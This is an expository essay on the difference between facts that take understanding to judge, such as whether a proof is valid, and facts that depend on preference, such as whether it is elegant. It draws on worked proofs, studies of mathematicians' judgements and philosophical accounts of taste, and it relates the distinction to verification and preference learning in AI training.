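# Facts That Take Understanding to Judge and Facts That Depend on Preference

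## The distinction and a worked example

Some questions about a piece of work have answers that don't depend on anyone's preferences, but a person has to understand the work to find them. The standard example is whether a mathematical proof is valid. Other questions can be answered only relative to someone's preferences, and whether the proof is elegant is at least partly such a question. Philosophers have argued over similar distinctions for centuries, but the practical interest is newer and comes mostly from artificial intelligence. Developers train and test AI systems against judgements of quality, and for each judgement they have to choose whether to check the work against an independent standard or fit a model to people's choices.

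### Three arguments for one formula

Add up the whole numbers from 1 to n and the total is n(n+1)/2. Here are three arguments for it.

Argument A pairs each term of the sum S = 1 + 2 + … + n with the term in the same position of the sum written backwards, n + (n−1) + … + 1. Each of the n pairs adds up to n+1, so 2S = n(n+1) and S = n(n+1)/2.

Argument B uses induction. The formula holds for n = 1, since 1 = (1 × 2)/2. Suppose it holds for some number k. Adding the next term gives k(k+1)/2 + (k+1), which equals (k+1)(k+2)/2, and that is the formula for k+1. So it holds for 1, therefore for 2, therefore for 3, and so on.

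Argument C relies on checking cases. For n = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the sums are 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, and the formula gives the same numbers. So the formula holds for every n.

A and B are valid, which means roughly that nobody can accept their starting points and consistently deny their conclusion. C's five calculations are correct and its conclusion is true, but it is not a proof, because a false formula can pass the same check. For example, n(n+1)/2 + (n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4)(n−5) passes because the added product is zero for every n from 1 to 5. At n = 6 it gives 141, but the true sum is 21.

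C can still persuade a reader, especially one who already believes the formula. A reader who knows more algebra can repair it if she can show that the sum is a quadratic polynomial in n. Three checks are then enough, because two quadratics that agree at three points agree everywhere. But C does not contain that step, so a reader who adds it has made a new argument.

A and B are both valid, but people can still differ over which is more elegant. An admirer of A may say that it relies on a single idea and shows where the n+1 comes from. An admirer of B may answer that induction needs no trick and carries over to sums of squares and cubes. The mathematician and philosopher Gian-Carlo Rota held that elegance "has to do with the presentation of mathematics" and only loosely with its content. *Reflecting on beauty* (2024) follows him in treating elegance as a quality of the proof rather than the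 result, so two proofs of one theorem can differ in elegance. Mathematicians' tastes do overlap, however. Johnson and Steinerberger (2019), in *Intuitions about Mathematical Beauty*, cite earlier surveys in which mathematicians agreed reasonably well on the most beautiful theorems but disagreed substantially about at least some proofs.

### The two kinds of property

The judge is the person, group or model that assesses an object x, which here is an argument. Validity is a function f(x) of the argument alone, with f(A) = f(B) = 1 and f(C) = 0. Judges' reports can differ, so we write r(x, u) for the report of a judge whose understanding of the material is u. A property is *understanding-dependent* if the right answer is f(x) regardless of anyone's preferences and r(x, u) matches f(x) more often as u grows.

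Three imaginary readers judge the arguments differently. The first accepts any argument whose conclusion she knows to be true, so she is right about A and B and wrong about C. The second misreads the word "suppose" in B, which is easy to misread, and thinks the argument assumes its own conclusion. He rejects B and accepts C, so he is right only about A. The third follows every step and gets all three right. The definition requires only a tendency, since an expert in a hurry can miss a gap that a careful student finds.

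Elegance needs a second input, so we can write it as g(x, θ), where θ stands for the preferences of the person or group we are asking about. Suppose a reader with preferences θ₁ values a single surprising idea, while a reader with preferences θ₂ values methods that transfer. Then g(A, θ₁) > g(B, θ₁), but g(A, θ₂) < g(B, θ₂). A property that varies with θ in this way is *preference-dependent*. The preferences need not be the judge's own. A teacher who prefers B may correctly judge that her students will find A more elegant.

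Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *2-Place and 1-Place Words* describes what happens when people forget the second input. His example is the pulp-magazine cover on which an alien monster carries off a woman. The artist assumes that the monster can see how attractive she is, as if attractiveness were a function of the woman alone, when it is a function of both an admirer and a woman. Yudkowsky's fix is to specify the admirer, which leaves an ordinary function of one input (programmers call this step currying) with a definite answer. Everyone, including the monster, can agree on how the woman scores by the artist's function, even though the monster uses a different function to decide whom to carry off.

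The same goes for proofs. "This person finds A more elegant" is true or false, and a colleague who guesses the reverse is mistaken. It is a psychological fact that she has the preferences θ₁, and one can discover it by asking her or watching what she chooses. It is a further fact that θ₁ ranks A above B. So validity and elegance are both matters of fact, but a statement about elegance is incomplete until someone says whose preferences count.

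### Two tests

One way to tell the two kinds of fact apart is to keep the object fixed, change the preferences, and see whether the right answer changes. Suppose every mathematician came to love arguments by example and find all others tedious. C would become popular and might win prizes, but the formula with the extra product would still fail at n = 6. If θ₂ replaces θ₁, however, the more elegant proof is B instead of A. The test uses the right answer rather than the reported one because preferences can also change what people report about validity. For example, a mathematician who badly wants a theorem may overlook a hole in its proof, which changes r(x, u) but not f(x).

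A second test is to hold preferences fixed, improve understanding, and see whether answers move towards one that was already right. A reader who works through the 141 example gives up C, which was not a proof even before she worked through it. Growing agreement is not enough to pass this test, because training together may bring people into agreement by shaping their taste. *The Universal Aesthetics of Mathematics* (2017) notes that people within one area of mathematics tend towards some consensus on which arguments are beautiful. It raises the question of whether proofs have a character that different people perceive alike or whether the shared taste is a product of mathematical socialisation. If study changes θ, the test has not been carried out, because it requires preferences to stay fixed.

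Kinnear and Inglis, in *Does understanding moderate aesthetic appraisals of proofs?*, come fairly close to running this test on beauty. They analysed responses from 146 second-year undergraduates who had read a version of Cantor's proof that the numbers between 0 and 1 are uncountable, meaning that no endless list can contain them all. The students rated how well adjectives such as "ingenious" and "striking" described the proof, and how well they had understood it. They also took a 12-question comprehension test and could summarise the proof in 40 words or fewer. The aesthetic ratings had almost no correlation with test scores (0.06) or summary quality (−0.02), and a weak one with self-rated understanding (0.24).

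This is modest evidence that understanding a proof better does not by itself settle how beautiful it is. Kinnear and Inglis compared different students on a single proof and did not follow any student whose understanding improved. The near-zero correlation shows only that students who understood more did not, on average, rate the proof higher or lower. Their ratings might still have been closer together, which is what the test is about. The study also doesn't compare beauty with validity, since the students knew from the instructions that the proof was correct.

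For some properties, the answer to both tests is yes. Value-laden categories are an example. Judging which side effects of a drug are "important" requires both an understanding of the drug and information about what people want.

### Understanding and access

A judge may also fail because she lacks access to the fact. Nobody can tell a room's temperature to the degree without a thermometer, and a physicist who understands heat thoroughly is hardly better at it than a child. The reader of argument C has full access, because the whole argument is on the page, so if she misjudges it, it is because she has not noticed what the argument leaves out. An instrument or a missing document fixes a lack of access, while a lack of understanding takes teaching, time or a better explanation. A reader may need both kinds of help with a proof that relies on a lemma in an unpublished manuscript.

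The thermometer example needs qualifying, because people can judge temperature to some extent by feel, and how well they do depends on the question. They are more consistent when they say which of two rooms is hotter than when they estimate a temperature as a number. Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021) make this point in *Mathematicians’ assessments of the explanatory value of proofs* to explain why they had mathematicians compare proofs in pairs.

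Mejía Ramos and colleagues also describe a case that is easy to mistake for preference-dependence. On some philosophical accounts, whether a proof explains its theorem does not depend on whether it gives anyone understanding. On others, a proof explains only *for* a particular reader, so it may explain the theorem to one reader and not to another. On the second view, explanatory value depends on the reader's knowledge and abilities as well as on the proof. A change in her tastes alone would not change whether the proof explains the theorem to her.

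### Is and ought, objective and subjective

David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that statements about what ought to be do not follow from statements about what is. The difference between f(x) and g(x, θ) is separate from this gap and concerns what a property varies with. "This reader finds A more elegant" states what is, even though elegance depends on preference. The reason for saying "You ought not to rely on C", which states what ought to be, is that C is invalid, and validity does not depend on preference. The two distinctions are related in one way, because an editor cannot learn whose preferences her journal should serve by studying A and B, however closely, and that may well be a question about what ought to be.

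"Objective" and "subjective" are closer, but each word covers more than one idea. People call a matter subjective when it depends on somebody's mental states, and they call a claim objective when logic or evidence can confirm it. How elegant A is for a given reader fits both descriptions, because it depends on her mental states and evidence can still confirm it. Whether a patient is in pain also depends on his mind, but not on what he or anyone else would like to be the case. Nor does the contrast separate facts that take understanding to judge from facts that don't. The number of lines in a proof and the proof's validity are both objective, but a child can count the lines without understanding the proof well enough to judge whether it is valid.

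Hume also wrote, in a passage that Johnson and Steinerberger quote, that beauty "is no quality in things themselves" and that each mind perceives a different beauty. In the notation above, each person would then have a separate θ. But θ can also stand for intersubjective preferences, which are broadly shared among the members of a group. Philosophers use a related term, "response-dependent", for concepts whose correct application depends on how certain judges would respond under certain conditions.

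### Verification, preference learning and a simple rule

*Verification* means checking an answer against a standard other than the judge's preference. A proof assistant verifies mathematics. It is a program that accepts a formally written proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. Tests verify software, though less completely.

*Preference learning* means fitting a model to people's choices between options, so that the model predicts what they would choose or optimises for it. In AI, the usual result is a reward model, which scores each output. Developers then train another system to produce outputs that score highly.

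The obvious rule is to verify properties that depend on understanding and learn preferences for those that depend on preference. Lambert teaches something close to this in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on training language models. He contrasts tasks that have a notion of correctness, such as a mathematical answer or a passing test, with questions like which of two poems is better, and says preferences are for cases where "there is no right answer". That is slightly too strong if g(x, θ) describes these cases correctly, since one poem can be better for a given reader.

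The rule applies to properties, not to whole fields. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts editors, juries and voters with compilers and proof checkers as ways of judging a work's value. It still counts mathematics and programming among the creative domains, because people ultimately decide which code to merge and which work gets a prize.

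The rule works well for the three arguments. Once someone has written A and B in a formal language, a proof assistant will accept both. It will also accept C's five calculations, but not the conclusion that the result holds for every n. Readers can then compare A with B, and a model of their choices can predict which one similar readers will prefer. Swapping the methods gives bad results. If enough voters pick C because it is short and easy, a model that learns from their votes will rank it first even though it is not a proof. If someone measures elegance by counting lines, the count will be exact but may not match anybody's taste. But this is about as easy a case as there could be for the rule, because a checker for validity exists, the arguments are a few lines long, and nobody is likely to confuse A's validity with its elegance.

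## Logical validity and why judging it takes understanding

### Validity, soundness and proof

An argument is *valid* if there is no case in which its premises are true and its conclusion is false. A case is any way things could be, actual or not. The argument "Everyone admires someone, so there is someone whom everyone admires" is invalid because, in a world of two people who each admire only themselves, the premise is true and the conclusion is false. The reverse argument is valid because if there is one person whom everyone admires, then everyone admires at least that person, however many people there are.

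A *sound* argument is a valid one with true premises. "All fish have gills, whales are fish, so whales have gills" is valid but not sound, because whales are not fish. A true conclusion doesn't show that an argument is valid, either. "All mammals breathe air, whales breathe air, so whales are mammals" contains only true statements, but it is invalid because the same reasoning would lead to the conclusion that lizards, which also breathe air, are mammals.

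Persuasiveness differs from validity because it is a fact about readers. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos, in *On the persuasiveness of visual arguments in mathematics*, found that research mathematicians and successful students rated a visual argument as significantly more persuasive when text described the image. The text may have helped some of them see why the argument worked. But their ratings don't show whether the argument is valid, because people can find an invalid argument persuasive.

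A *proof* is valid when each step follows from the axioms, known results or earlier steps, and the steps are small enough for its readers to see that they follow. Argument C fails at its last step, which goes from five values of n to all of them. The formula for 1 + 2 + … + n does follow from the axioms of arithmetic, so "here are the axioms, therefore the formula" is technically a valid argument, but it is useless as a proof because it omits the steps readers need to see why the formula follows. How small the steps must be depends on the readers, which complicates the claim that validity does not depend on the judge.

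### What a machine can check

A *formal proof* fixes how large each step can be. It is a finite list of lines in an artificial language, and each line must be an axiom, a premise or the result of applying one of a few stated rules to earlier lines. One rule allows the line Q whenever P and "if P then Q" are already on the list. A program such as a proof assistant can check the proof by comparing symbols line by line, without using the meanings of P and Q. The check always finishes because the list is finite.

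It is much harder to find out whether a formula is valid when nobody has supplied a proof. If the formula only combines whole sentences with "and", "or", "not" and "if", a program can go through the cases. Ten sentences give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of true and false. First-order logic adds "for every" and "there is", which makes the number of cases infinite, and some of the cases are themselves infinite. Consider this formula, where < can stand for any relation:

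If x < y and y < z always imply x < z, and for every x there is some y with x < y, then x < x for some x.

The formula is true in every finite case. If you start anywhere and keep moving to something greater, you must eventually return to something you have already passed, and the first condition then makes that thing less than itself. But the formula is false for the whole numbers in their usual order, so a program that tried finite cases one after another would never find the counterexample.

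Logicians can deal with this particular formula by other means, but Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved in 1936 that first-order validity is undecidable. This means that no program can correctly report, in finitely many steps for every first-order formula, whether the formula is valid. Kurt Gödel had already shown that every valid first-order formula has a formal proof, so a program that generates all possible proofs will eventually find one for any valid formula. If the formula is invalid, however, the search never stops, and someone waiting can't tell whether a proof is about to appear. Each formula is still either valid or not, even though no general method can determine which.

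### All horses have the same colour

Mathematicians mostly write informal proofs, in ordinary language mixed with symbols, so the reader has to understand the steps instead of comparing symbols as the program does. This can go wrong, as in a well-known flawed induction that supposedly proves that any n horses are all the same colour.

For n = 1 the claim is true, because a horse has the same colour as itself. Suppose it is true for every group of k horses, and consider any k+1 horses in a row. The first k horses all have the same colour, and so do the last k. The horses in the middle belong to both groups, so all k+1 horses have the same colour. The claim therefore holds for 2, then for 3, and so on.

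The mistake is in the step from one horse to two. A row of k+1 horses has k−1 horses in the middle, so when k = 1 there are none. Each horse has the same colour as itself, but no middle horse links the two. All the later steps are valid. If any two horses had the same colour, any three would too, because the middle horse would match both others.

A reader can easily miss this because the step works when she tries it on a row of four horses, or ten. The phrase "the horses in the middle" suggests that there are some, and most people picture a row of several. She can tell from the conclusion that the argument contains a mistake, but not where it is. The reader who misread "suppose" in argument B would also reject this argument, but for the same bad reason.

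If we change "have the same colour" to "belong to the same species", the conclusion becomes true but the argument still has the same flaw. The reader no longer has a false conclusion to make her suspicious.

### What understanding contributes

To find the flaw, a reader has to recognise that "every group of k horses" includes groups of one. She also has to supply the unstated principle that two single-coloured groups have the same colour if they share a member. Then she has to notice that nothing in the argument shows that the groups do share a member, and that they don't when k = 1.

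Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, describes how a reader decides whether a new statement follows. The reader works out which earlier statements support it and which general principle, or warrant, connects them. If the argument omits the warrant, the reader must infer it and judge whether it is acceptable.

People with limited training often misjudge whether an argument is valid. Selden and Selden, whose work Weber reviews, gave eight undergraduates four arguments, only one of them valid, for the statement "if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n". The students did no better than chance at first, but they improved when the interview made them reflect on the arguments. In another study Weber reviews, only six of thirteen mathematics students rejected a flawed proof, and only two of those had a legitimate mathematical reason. Some trainee primary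 teachers judged largely by appearance, accepting flawed arguments set out in two columns and rejecting valid ones written as paragraphs.

The improvement among Selden and Selden's students fits the idea that judging validity takes understanding, since reflecting on an argument about divisibility is unlikely to change anyone's tastes. But the study included only eight students, and the interviewers' questions may have hinted at the answers.

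Weber then gave eight research mathematicians the same four arguments, followed by harder ones. Six finished the first four in under ten minutes. They used formal reasoning and built missing sub-proofs, but they also reasoned informally and tried examples. Examples can't establish a general claim, but they are a good way to find a fault. Trying k = 1 is enough to refute the horse argument, however many larger values work.

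### How experts judge informal proofs

Experts have to fill gaps too, because authors leave them on purpose. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024) draws on 95 interviews, nearly all with editors of mathematics journals, and more than 100 referee reports and other pieces of correspondence. Writing out every step would make most proofs too long to take in, so authors omit the routine ones, but some readers may not be able to follow steps that others find routine. Referees seldom read line by line and instead concentrate on key places and anything that looks suspicious. They find outright mistakes less often than passages they can't follow. Authors can usually fill the gap when asked, but occasionally they withdraw the paper.

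A serious error can go unnoticed in this kind of reading for years. In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood pointed out that Kempe had not considered some possible configurations. The horse argument also misses a case, but Kempe's mistake is much harder to see. De Toffoli and Fontanari (2023), in *Recalcitrant Disagreement in Mathematics*, note that nobody objected once Heawood had pointed it out. They say that disputes over a modern proof tend to be short because mathematicians write in enough detail to trace a problem to a particular step. If somebody finds a counterexample to the theorem, mathematicians should be able to find the line that fails.

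Some disputes about validity continue even after people hear an objection. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians whether an argument from undergraduate calculus was valid. The argument used substitutions and limits to reach the familiar rule that the integral of 1/x is ln x plus a constant. According to Hanna and Larvor's *As Thurston Says?*, 29 of them (27%) judged it valid and 80 (73%) judged it invalid. Those who rejected it gave three different reasons. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Those who accepted it were less confident than those who rejected it, but they usually kept their verdict after reading a reason other mathematicians had given for rejecting it.

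Inglis and colleagues take this as evidence against a single standard of validity among contemporary mathematicians. Hanna and Larvor are more cautious, suggesting that some participants may have read quickly, and quick readers tend to approve of arguments for things they already believe. Others may have treated the text as a recipe and meant, by calling it valid, that they could turn it into a valid argument themselves.

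Haste alone doesn't explain the results very well. People who had only overlooked the gap should often change their minds when shown it, but most of those who had accepted the argument did not. They could have been stubborn, but it seems at least as likely that many saw the gap and thought it harmless. The split between pure and applied mathematicians fits this reading, since the two groups may expect different amounts of justification. If so, the participants disagreed about how much a proof has to spell out, though they may have agreed about whether the calculus worked.

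The calculus argument also seems to be unusual. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians whether each of five arguments was a proof. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, but there was a strong consensus that the typical proofs, which used standard methods, were valid. They regarded the two controversial arguments as atypical and knew that many colleagues might judge them differently.

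Weber (2015) helps to explain this pattern by treating "proof" as a cluster concept, like "mother". One woman usually gives birth to a child, is its genetic parent and brings it up, but when different women do these things, people use terms such as "birth mother" or "stepmother". A typical proof is deductive, convincing and understandable by a human mathematician, and it uses a notation with accepted rules. A long computer calculation may be deductive without being understandable, and a picture may be convincing without following accepted rules. On this account, people who disagree about whether such an argument is a proof may agree on all its features and differ only over which ones the word "proof" requires.

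Mathematicians do, however, have principles about which inferences from pictures to accept. On a graph of x − sin x, the curve appears to rise all the way and to cross the axis at zero. A slightly different function would look the same, so the picture can't establish either point. But a reader who already knows that the function always rises can see that it crosses the axis only once, even if the curve is drawn badly. Hanna and Larvor describe a study of which inferences professors accept in undergraduate teaching. Very few accepted those that depend on precise drawing, while slightly more than half accepted those that don't.

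The author's identity can also affect the verdict. According to *The role of authorial context in mathematicians evaluations of proof*, most mathematicians accepted an argument when they thought a colleague had written it, but were more critical of the same argument when they thought an undergraduate had. This could be prejudice, but it could also be reasonable, because a marker wants to know whether the student could fill a gap in the argument, while a referee may assume the author can.

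### Whether the choice of logic is a preference

Two people can understand every line of an argument and still disagree about its validity because they accept different rules. The law of excluded middle says that for any statement P, either P or not P. The following argument uses it to show that there are irrational numbers a and b for which aᵇ is rational. The number √2 raised to the power √2 is either rational or irrational. If it is rational, let a and b both be √2. If it is irrational, let a be that number and b be √2. Then aᵇ is √2 raised to the power √2 × √2, which is (√2)² = 2. Either way, there is a suitable pair.

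Intuitionists hold that proving something exists means showing how to construct it. They reject this argument because it doesn't show which pair works. They can still accept the conclusion, since √2 raised to the power log₂9 is 3, and a reader can check that pair directly. De Toffoli and Fontanari point out that disputes over logical principles often persist, unlike most disputes over a particular proof.

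The philosophers JC Beall and Greg Restall defend logical pluralism, the view that there is more than one correct account of what follows from what. They keep the definition of validity in terms of cases but argue that "case" has several acceptable meanings. If cases are complete and consistent possible worlds, the result is classical logic, which includes excluded middle. If cases are stages in the construction of mathematical knowledge, where some statements may be neither established nor refuted, the result is intuitionistic logic. If cases are situations that may be incomplete or inconsistent, the result is a relevant logic, in which a contradiction does not imply every other statement.

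One could argue from this that validity is partly a matter of preference. An argument doesn't determine which logic to judge it by, so we should write f(x, L), where L is the logic. People choose L at least partly for what they want from mathematics. Someone who wants every proof of existence to provide a method of calculation has a reason to choose intuitionistic logic. If all mathematicians came to want this, they might stop calling the argument about √2 a proof. The right answer would then seem to have changed because preferences changed, even though the object stayed the same.

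Saying that the mathematicians have started to ask a different question isn't enough to separate validity from elegance. The argument would still be valid by classical rules and invalid by intuitionistic ones, and both sides can agree on that today. But once we specify the preferences θ, which proof is more elegant by θ is also fixed.

We can write down the rules of a logic without mentioning what anybody likes, and a program can apply them without consulting the people who chose them. To specify θ, however, we have to describe what somebody likes, and if the description doesn't cover a new proof, we have to find out more about that person. Preferences may explain why a mathematician asks whether an argument is intuitionistically valid, but they don't help answer the question.

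The choice of logic also matters less than it may seem. Intuitionistic logic and the usual relevant logics accept only inferences that classical logic accepts, so an argument that fails classically, like the horse argument, fails in all of them. Many intuitionists would also deny that they chose their logic because they liked it. They think classical mathematicians are wrong about what "or" and "there is" mean. If they are right, people who accept the argument about √2 are making a mistake.

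### How much detail a proof needs

The required level of detail is harder to specify than the logic, because mathematicians rarely write it down as a set of rules. Hamami (2019), in *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, describes what he calls the standard view, on which a proof is rigorous if and only if someone can routinely translate it into a formal proof. This would tie informal proofs to something a machine can check. But a translation that is routine for a specialist may be impossible for a student, so whether it is routine depends on the reader's knowledge. It does not depend on her tastes, since a change in those would not make the translation any easier.

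Weatherall and Wolfson (2024), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, review several objections to the standard view, among them that mathematicians rarely formalise their proofs and that one informal proof may have many different formal versions. They also reverse the usual explanation. In their view, good proofs can usually be formalised because logicians designed formal systems to capture arguments that mathematicians already accepted. If they are right, mathematical practice came before the formal rules, which would make the standard of validity a human product. But people can develop a practice of working out what follows from what without deciding each case by what they like.

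Preferences more clearly affect how much detail a proof needs. Auslander (2008) observes that standards of proof change over time and differ between mathematicians at any one time. A column in CMS Notes argues that rigour is relative to an audience, and notes that mathematicians give more or less rigorous proofs depending on the context. An editor who wants short papers and one who worries about errors may reasonably ask for different amounts of detail. So we need another input, s, for the standard of detail, which makes the function f(x, L, s), and what people want influences s.

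But s matters only for gaps that someone can fill. No amount of extra detail would get the horse argument from one horse to two, so it fails by every standard. The calculus argument may have had a gap that a competent reader could fill. If so, it could pass by one standard and fail by another, and the 109 mathematicians may have applied different standards when judging its validity. Argument C falls in between, because the fact about quadratics that repairs it supplies most of the proof.

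Judges can state their standard openly, as the organisers of First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research mathematics, did when they paid experts to grade the systems' answers. The organisers counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and likely to be easy to patch, which Scientific American compares to a journal accepting a paper with minor revisions. A stricter standard could have failed some of the same answers. The graders still had to understand each proof to tell whether a flaw was minor, and Harvard FAS reports that one of the main findings was that the solutions were hard to check.

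## Elegance and what it means for a fact to depend on preference

### A proof to disagree about

If finitely many points in a plane do not all lie on one line, then some line passes through exactly two of them. This is the Sylvester–Gallai theorem.

L. M. Kelly's proof pairs every line through at least two of the points with each point not on it. There are only finitely many such pairs, so in one of them the distance from point to line is the smallest. Call that point P and that line ℓ, and suppose that ℓ contains at least three of the points. Let Q be the place on ℓ nearest to P. At least two of the three points lie on the same side of Q, though one of them may be at Q itself. Call the nearer one R and the farther one S. Q is closer to the line through P and S than it is to P, and moving from Q towards S only reduces the distance to that line. So R is closer to that line than P is to ℓ.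 This contradicts the choice of P and ℓ as the closest pair, so ℓ contains exactly two of the points.

Martin Aigner and Günter Ziegler included this proof in *Proofs from the Book* and called it "simply the best". Their title refers to Paul Erdős's idea of a book in which God keeps the perfect proof of every theorem. The blog post *The Purpose of Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026) also gives Kelly's proof as an example of a proof from the Book.

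Now imagine two mathematicians, Nadia and Tom, who know the proof well enough to reconstruct it from memory and explain why it needs the number of points to be finite. Nadia finds it elegant because the whole argument follows from a single choice, the smallest distance. Tom says it is not elegant, because the proof uses distance when the theorem is only about which points lie on which lines. Neither changes their mind after hearing the other's reason. Philosophers have given several accounts of what two such people are saying.

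### What they might mean

Contextualists think "elegant" relies on an unstated standard of taste, which the speaker or the setting supplies. On this view, Nadia means roughly "elegant by my standard" and Tom means "not elegant by mine". Both are right, which explains why neither seems to have made a mistake. But then it is hard to see what they disagree about. If Nadia says "I'm hungry" and Tom says "I'm not", he hasn't contradicted her, yet "No, it isn't" is a natural reply to "It's elegant".

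A contextualist could say instead that the standard belongs to a group, such as mathematicians in general. That restores the contradiction, but then a survey could settle the matter. Tom probably wouldn't change his mind if he learned that most of his colleagues side with Nadia. He would say that they have poor taste. A contextualist could also reply that Tom and Nadia are really arguing about which standard to adopt. This fits editors choosing one proof for a textbook, but people also argue about elegance when they have no such choice to make.

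Max Kölbel, Peter Lasersohn and John MacFarlane defend relativist accounts, on which Nadia and Tom disagree about the same claim. The claim itself doesn't mention a standard of taste, but it is true relative to Nadia's taste and false relative to Tom's. In MacFarlane's version, its truth depends on the taste of whoever is assessing it, even if somebody else made the claim. Suppose Tom comes to love the proof ten years later. A contextualist would say his old remark was true, because it was about his taste at the time. MacFarlane would say Tom should now call it false and take it back. It would sound natural for Tom to say "I was wrong about that proof", but also "I didn't use to like it".

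Expressivists think that calling a proof elegant expresses admiration, as applause does, rather than describing the proof. On this view, Nadia and Tom are like two people in an audience, one clapping and one booing. Their attitudes clash, but neither believes anything false. Expressivists have trouble with sentences that use "elegant" without expressing admiration. Tom can say "If Kelly's proof is elegant, it belongs in the course" without admiring the proof. If Nadia later persuades him that it is elegant, he can conclude that it belongs in the course. That inference works only if "elegant" means the same in both premises, so expressivists have to explain what it means in the "if" clause. Peter Geach raised this problem for expressivism about ethics, and expressivists have since offered several rather technical answers.

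Response-dependence is associated above all with Mark Johnston, who introduced the term, and with Philip Pettit and Crispin Wright. Applied to elegance, the usual formula is:

A proof is elegant if and only if suitable judges would take a certain kind of pleasure in it under suitable conditions.

The formula must specify who the judges are and what the conditions are. If "suitable" just meant "whatever it takes to get the right answer", validity would satisfy the formula too, because judges who had whatever it takes would call all and only the valid proofs valid. Wright also asks which side of the formula explains the other. Good judges accept a valid argument because it is valid, whereas if elegance is response-dependent, a proof is elegant because good judges would enjoy it. Pettit uses response-dependence more widely, to explain how people come to have concepts at all, and thinks it is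 compatible with realism about the properties those concepts pick out.

Nadia and Tom are a problem for the formula. If the suitable judges are mathematicians who fully understand the proof and have had time to think about it, both qualify, but only one of them enjoys it. So either there is no fact about whether Kelly's proof is elegant, or the formula has to specify which qualified judges count, which amounts to specifying θ, the preferences in g(x, θ). Some versions specify judges as they actually are now, so the proof would remain elegant even if everyone's taste changed tomorrow. Elegance still depends on preference in these versions, because today's value of θ is part of the definition.

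The remaining possibility is that "elegant" refers to a feature of the proof itself. G. H. Hardy gave six marks of a beautiful proof: economy, significance, depth, generality, unexpectedness and inevitability. He thought that recognising them took years of mathematical experience. If he was right, and elegance is like beauty in this respect, then it takes understanding to judge, as validity does, and either Nadia or Tom is wrong. But Tom can agree that Kelly's proof is economical and still deny that it is elegant, without seeming to misunderstand the word. Adding more features to the definition doesn't help much, because Nadia and Tom could agree about every feature and still weigh them differently.

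The way mathematicians use the word "elegant" also counts against equating elegance with economy. In *Beauty Is Not Simplicity*, Inglis and Aberdein (2014) had 225 mathematicians each think of a proof they had recently read and rate how well 80 adjectives described it. Neither "beautiful" nor "elegant" correlated strongly with "simple".

Rota proposed a different objective feature. He believed that mathematicians agree about which proofs are enlightening and mistake this enlightenment for beauty. He was explaining beauty rather than elegance, which he linked to presentation, but his account could be extended to elegance. Perhaps Tom follows every step of Kelly's proof and still feels that it doesn't show him why the theorem is true. If so, he and Nadia differ in how enlightened they are, and Rota could say that Tom's understanding is less complete than it looked. But Tom might see exactly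 why the theorem is true and still dislike the proof. Rota would then have to say that Tom finds the proof beautiful without knowing it, which is hard to believe.

The evidence on Rota's view is mixed. Kinnear and Inglis found almost no correlation between students' comprehension of Cantor's proof and their aesthetic ratings of it. In a study by Semir Zeki and colleagues, however, 15 mathematicians rated 60 equations and gave higher beauty ratings to the ones they understood better. But even after the researchers accounted for understanding, the beauty ratings varied with activity in a brain region that also responds to beauty in art and music. Enlightenment may well be only one of the things people enjoy in mathematics.

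### Whether a disagreement can be faultless

A *faultless disagreement* is one in which one person believes something, another believes the opposite, and neither has made a mistake. Nadia and Tom's disagreement looks like an example, but some philosophers think that faultless disagreement is incoherent. Nadia believes that the proof is elegant and Tom believes that it is not, so Nadia should accept that Tom's belief is false. Believing something false is a mistake, so she should accept that Tom has made a mistake. By the same reasoning, Tom should accept that Nadia has made one.

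A relativist can deny that every false belief is a mistake of the relevant kind. Tom's belief is false by Nadia's standard, but perhaps he need only believe what is true by his own, and he has done that. The critic will then ask why this is still a disagreement if each person is succeeding at a separate task. MacFarlane grants much of this objection, accepting that nobody can consistently judge, from a single standpoint, that both beliefs are accurate. The disagreement is faultless only in the weaker sense that neither person formed the belief improperly.

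Contextualists avoid the contradiction by giving up the idea that the two beliefs are opposed, and expressivists avoid it by giving up the idea that the two people disagree in belief. Expressivism seems to lose the least, because a clash of attitudes is a real conflict. If Nadia and Tom have to choose one proof for a course, they can't both get what they want, even if they agree on every fact about the proof and about each other.

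If Tom accepted the argument that all horses have the same colour and Nadia rejected it, she would point to the faulty step from one horse to two, and nobody would look for a sense in which both were right. With elegance, contextualists, relativists and expressivists can all agree that the proof suits Nadia's taste and not Tom's, but they disagree about how the word "elegant" relates to that fact. Only an objective account like Hardy's leaves a further question about which of them is right.

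### One proof and 112 mathematicians

Surveys alone can't show which of these accounts is right. Mathematicians could all be wrong in the same way about a proof's beauty, and they could also disagree about something that has a right answer, as Inglis and Aberdein (2014) point out in *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*. Surveys can still show whether tastes are intersubjective or peculiar to each person.

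Inglis and Aberdein showed Kelly's proof to 112 mathematicians at American universities: 47 PhD students, 12 postdocs, 52 faculty members and one who did not state a position. Most (83%) worked in pure mathematics. The participants rated how accurately each of 20 adjectives described the proof, on a five-point scale. Four of the adjectives ("ingenious", "inspired", "profound" and "striking") made up an aesthetics score from 4 to 20.

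Since the proof came from the Book, Inglis and Aberdein expected most participants to rate it fairly highly. But 60.4% of them scored it below the midpoint of 12, and only 31.5% scored it above. The participants fell into three groups. One group of 51 found the proof beautiful, precise, useful and not intricate. Another 25 found it useful but gave it low scores for everything else, and the remaining 36 gave it low scores on all four scales, especially aesthetics. Neither research area nor career stage significantly predicted the ratings, and Inglis and Aberdein say they don't have a good hypothesis for the differences. But the study included only 12 postdocs and 19 people outside pure mathematics, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

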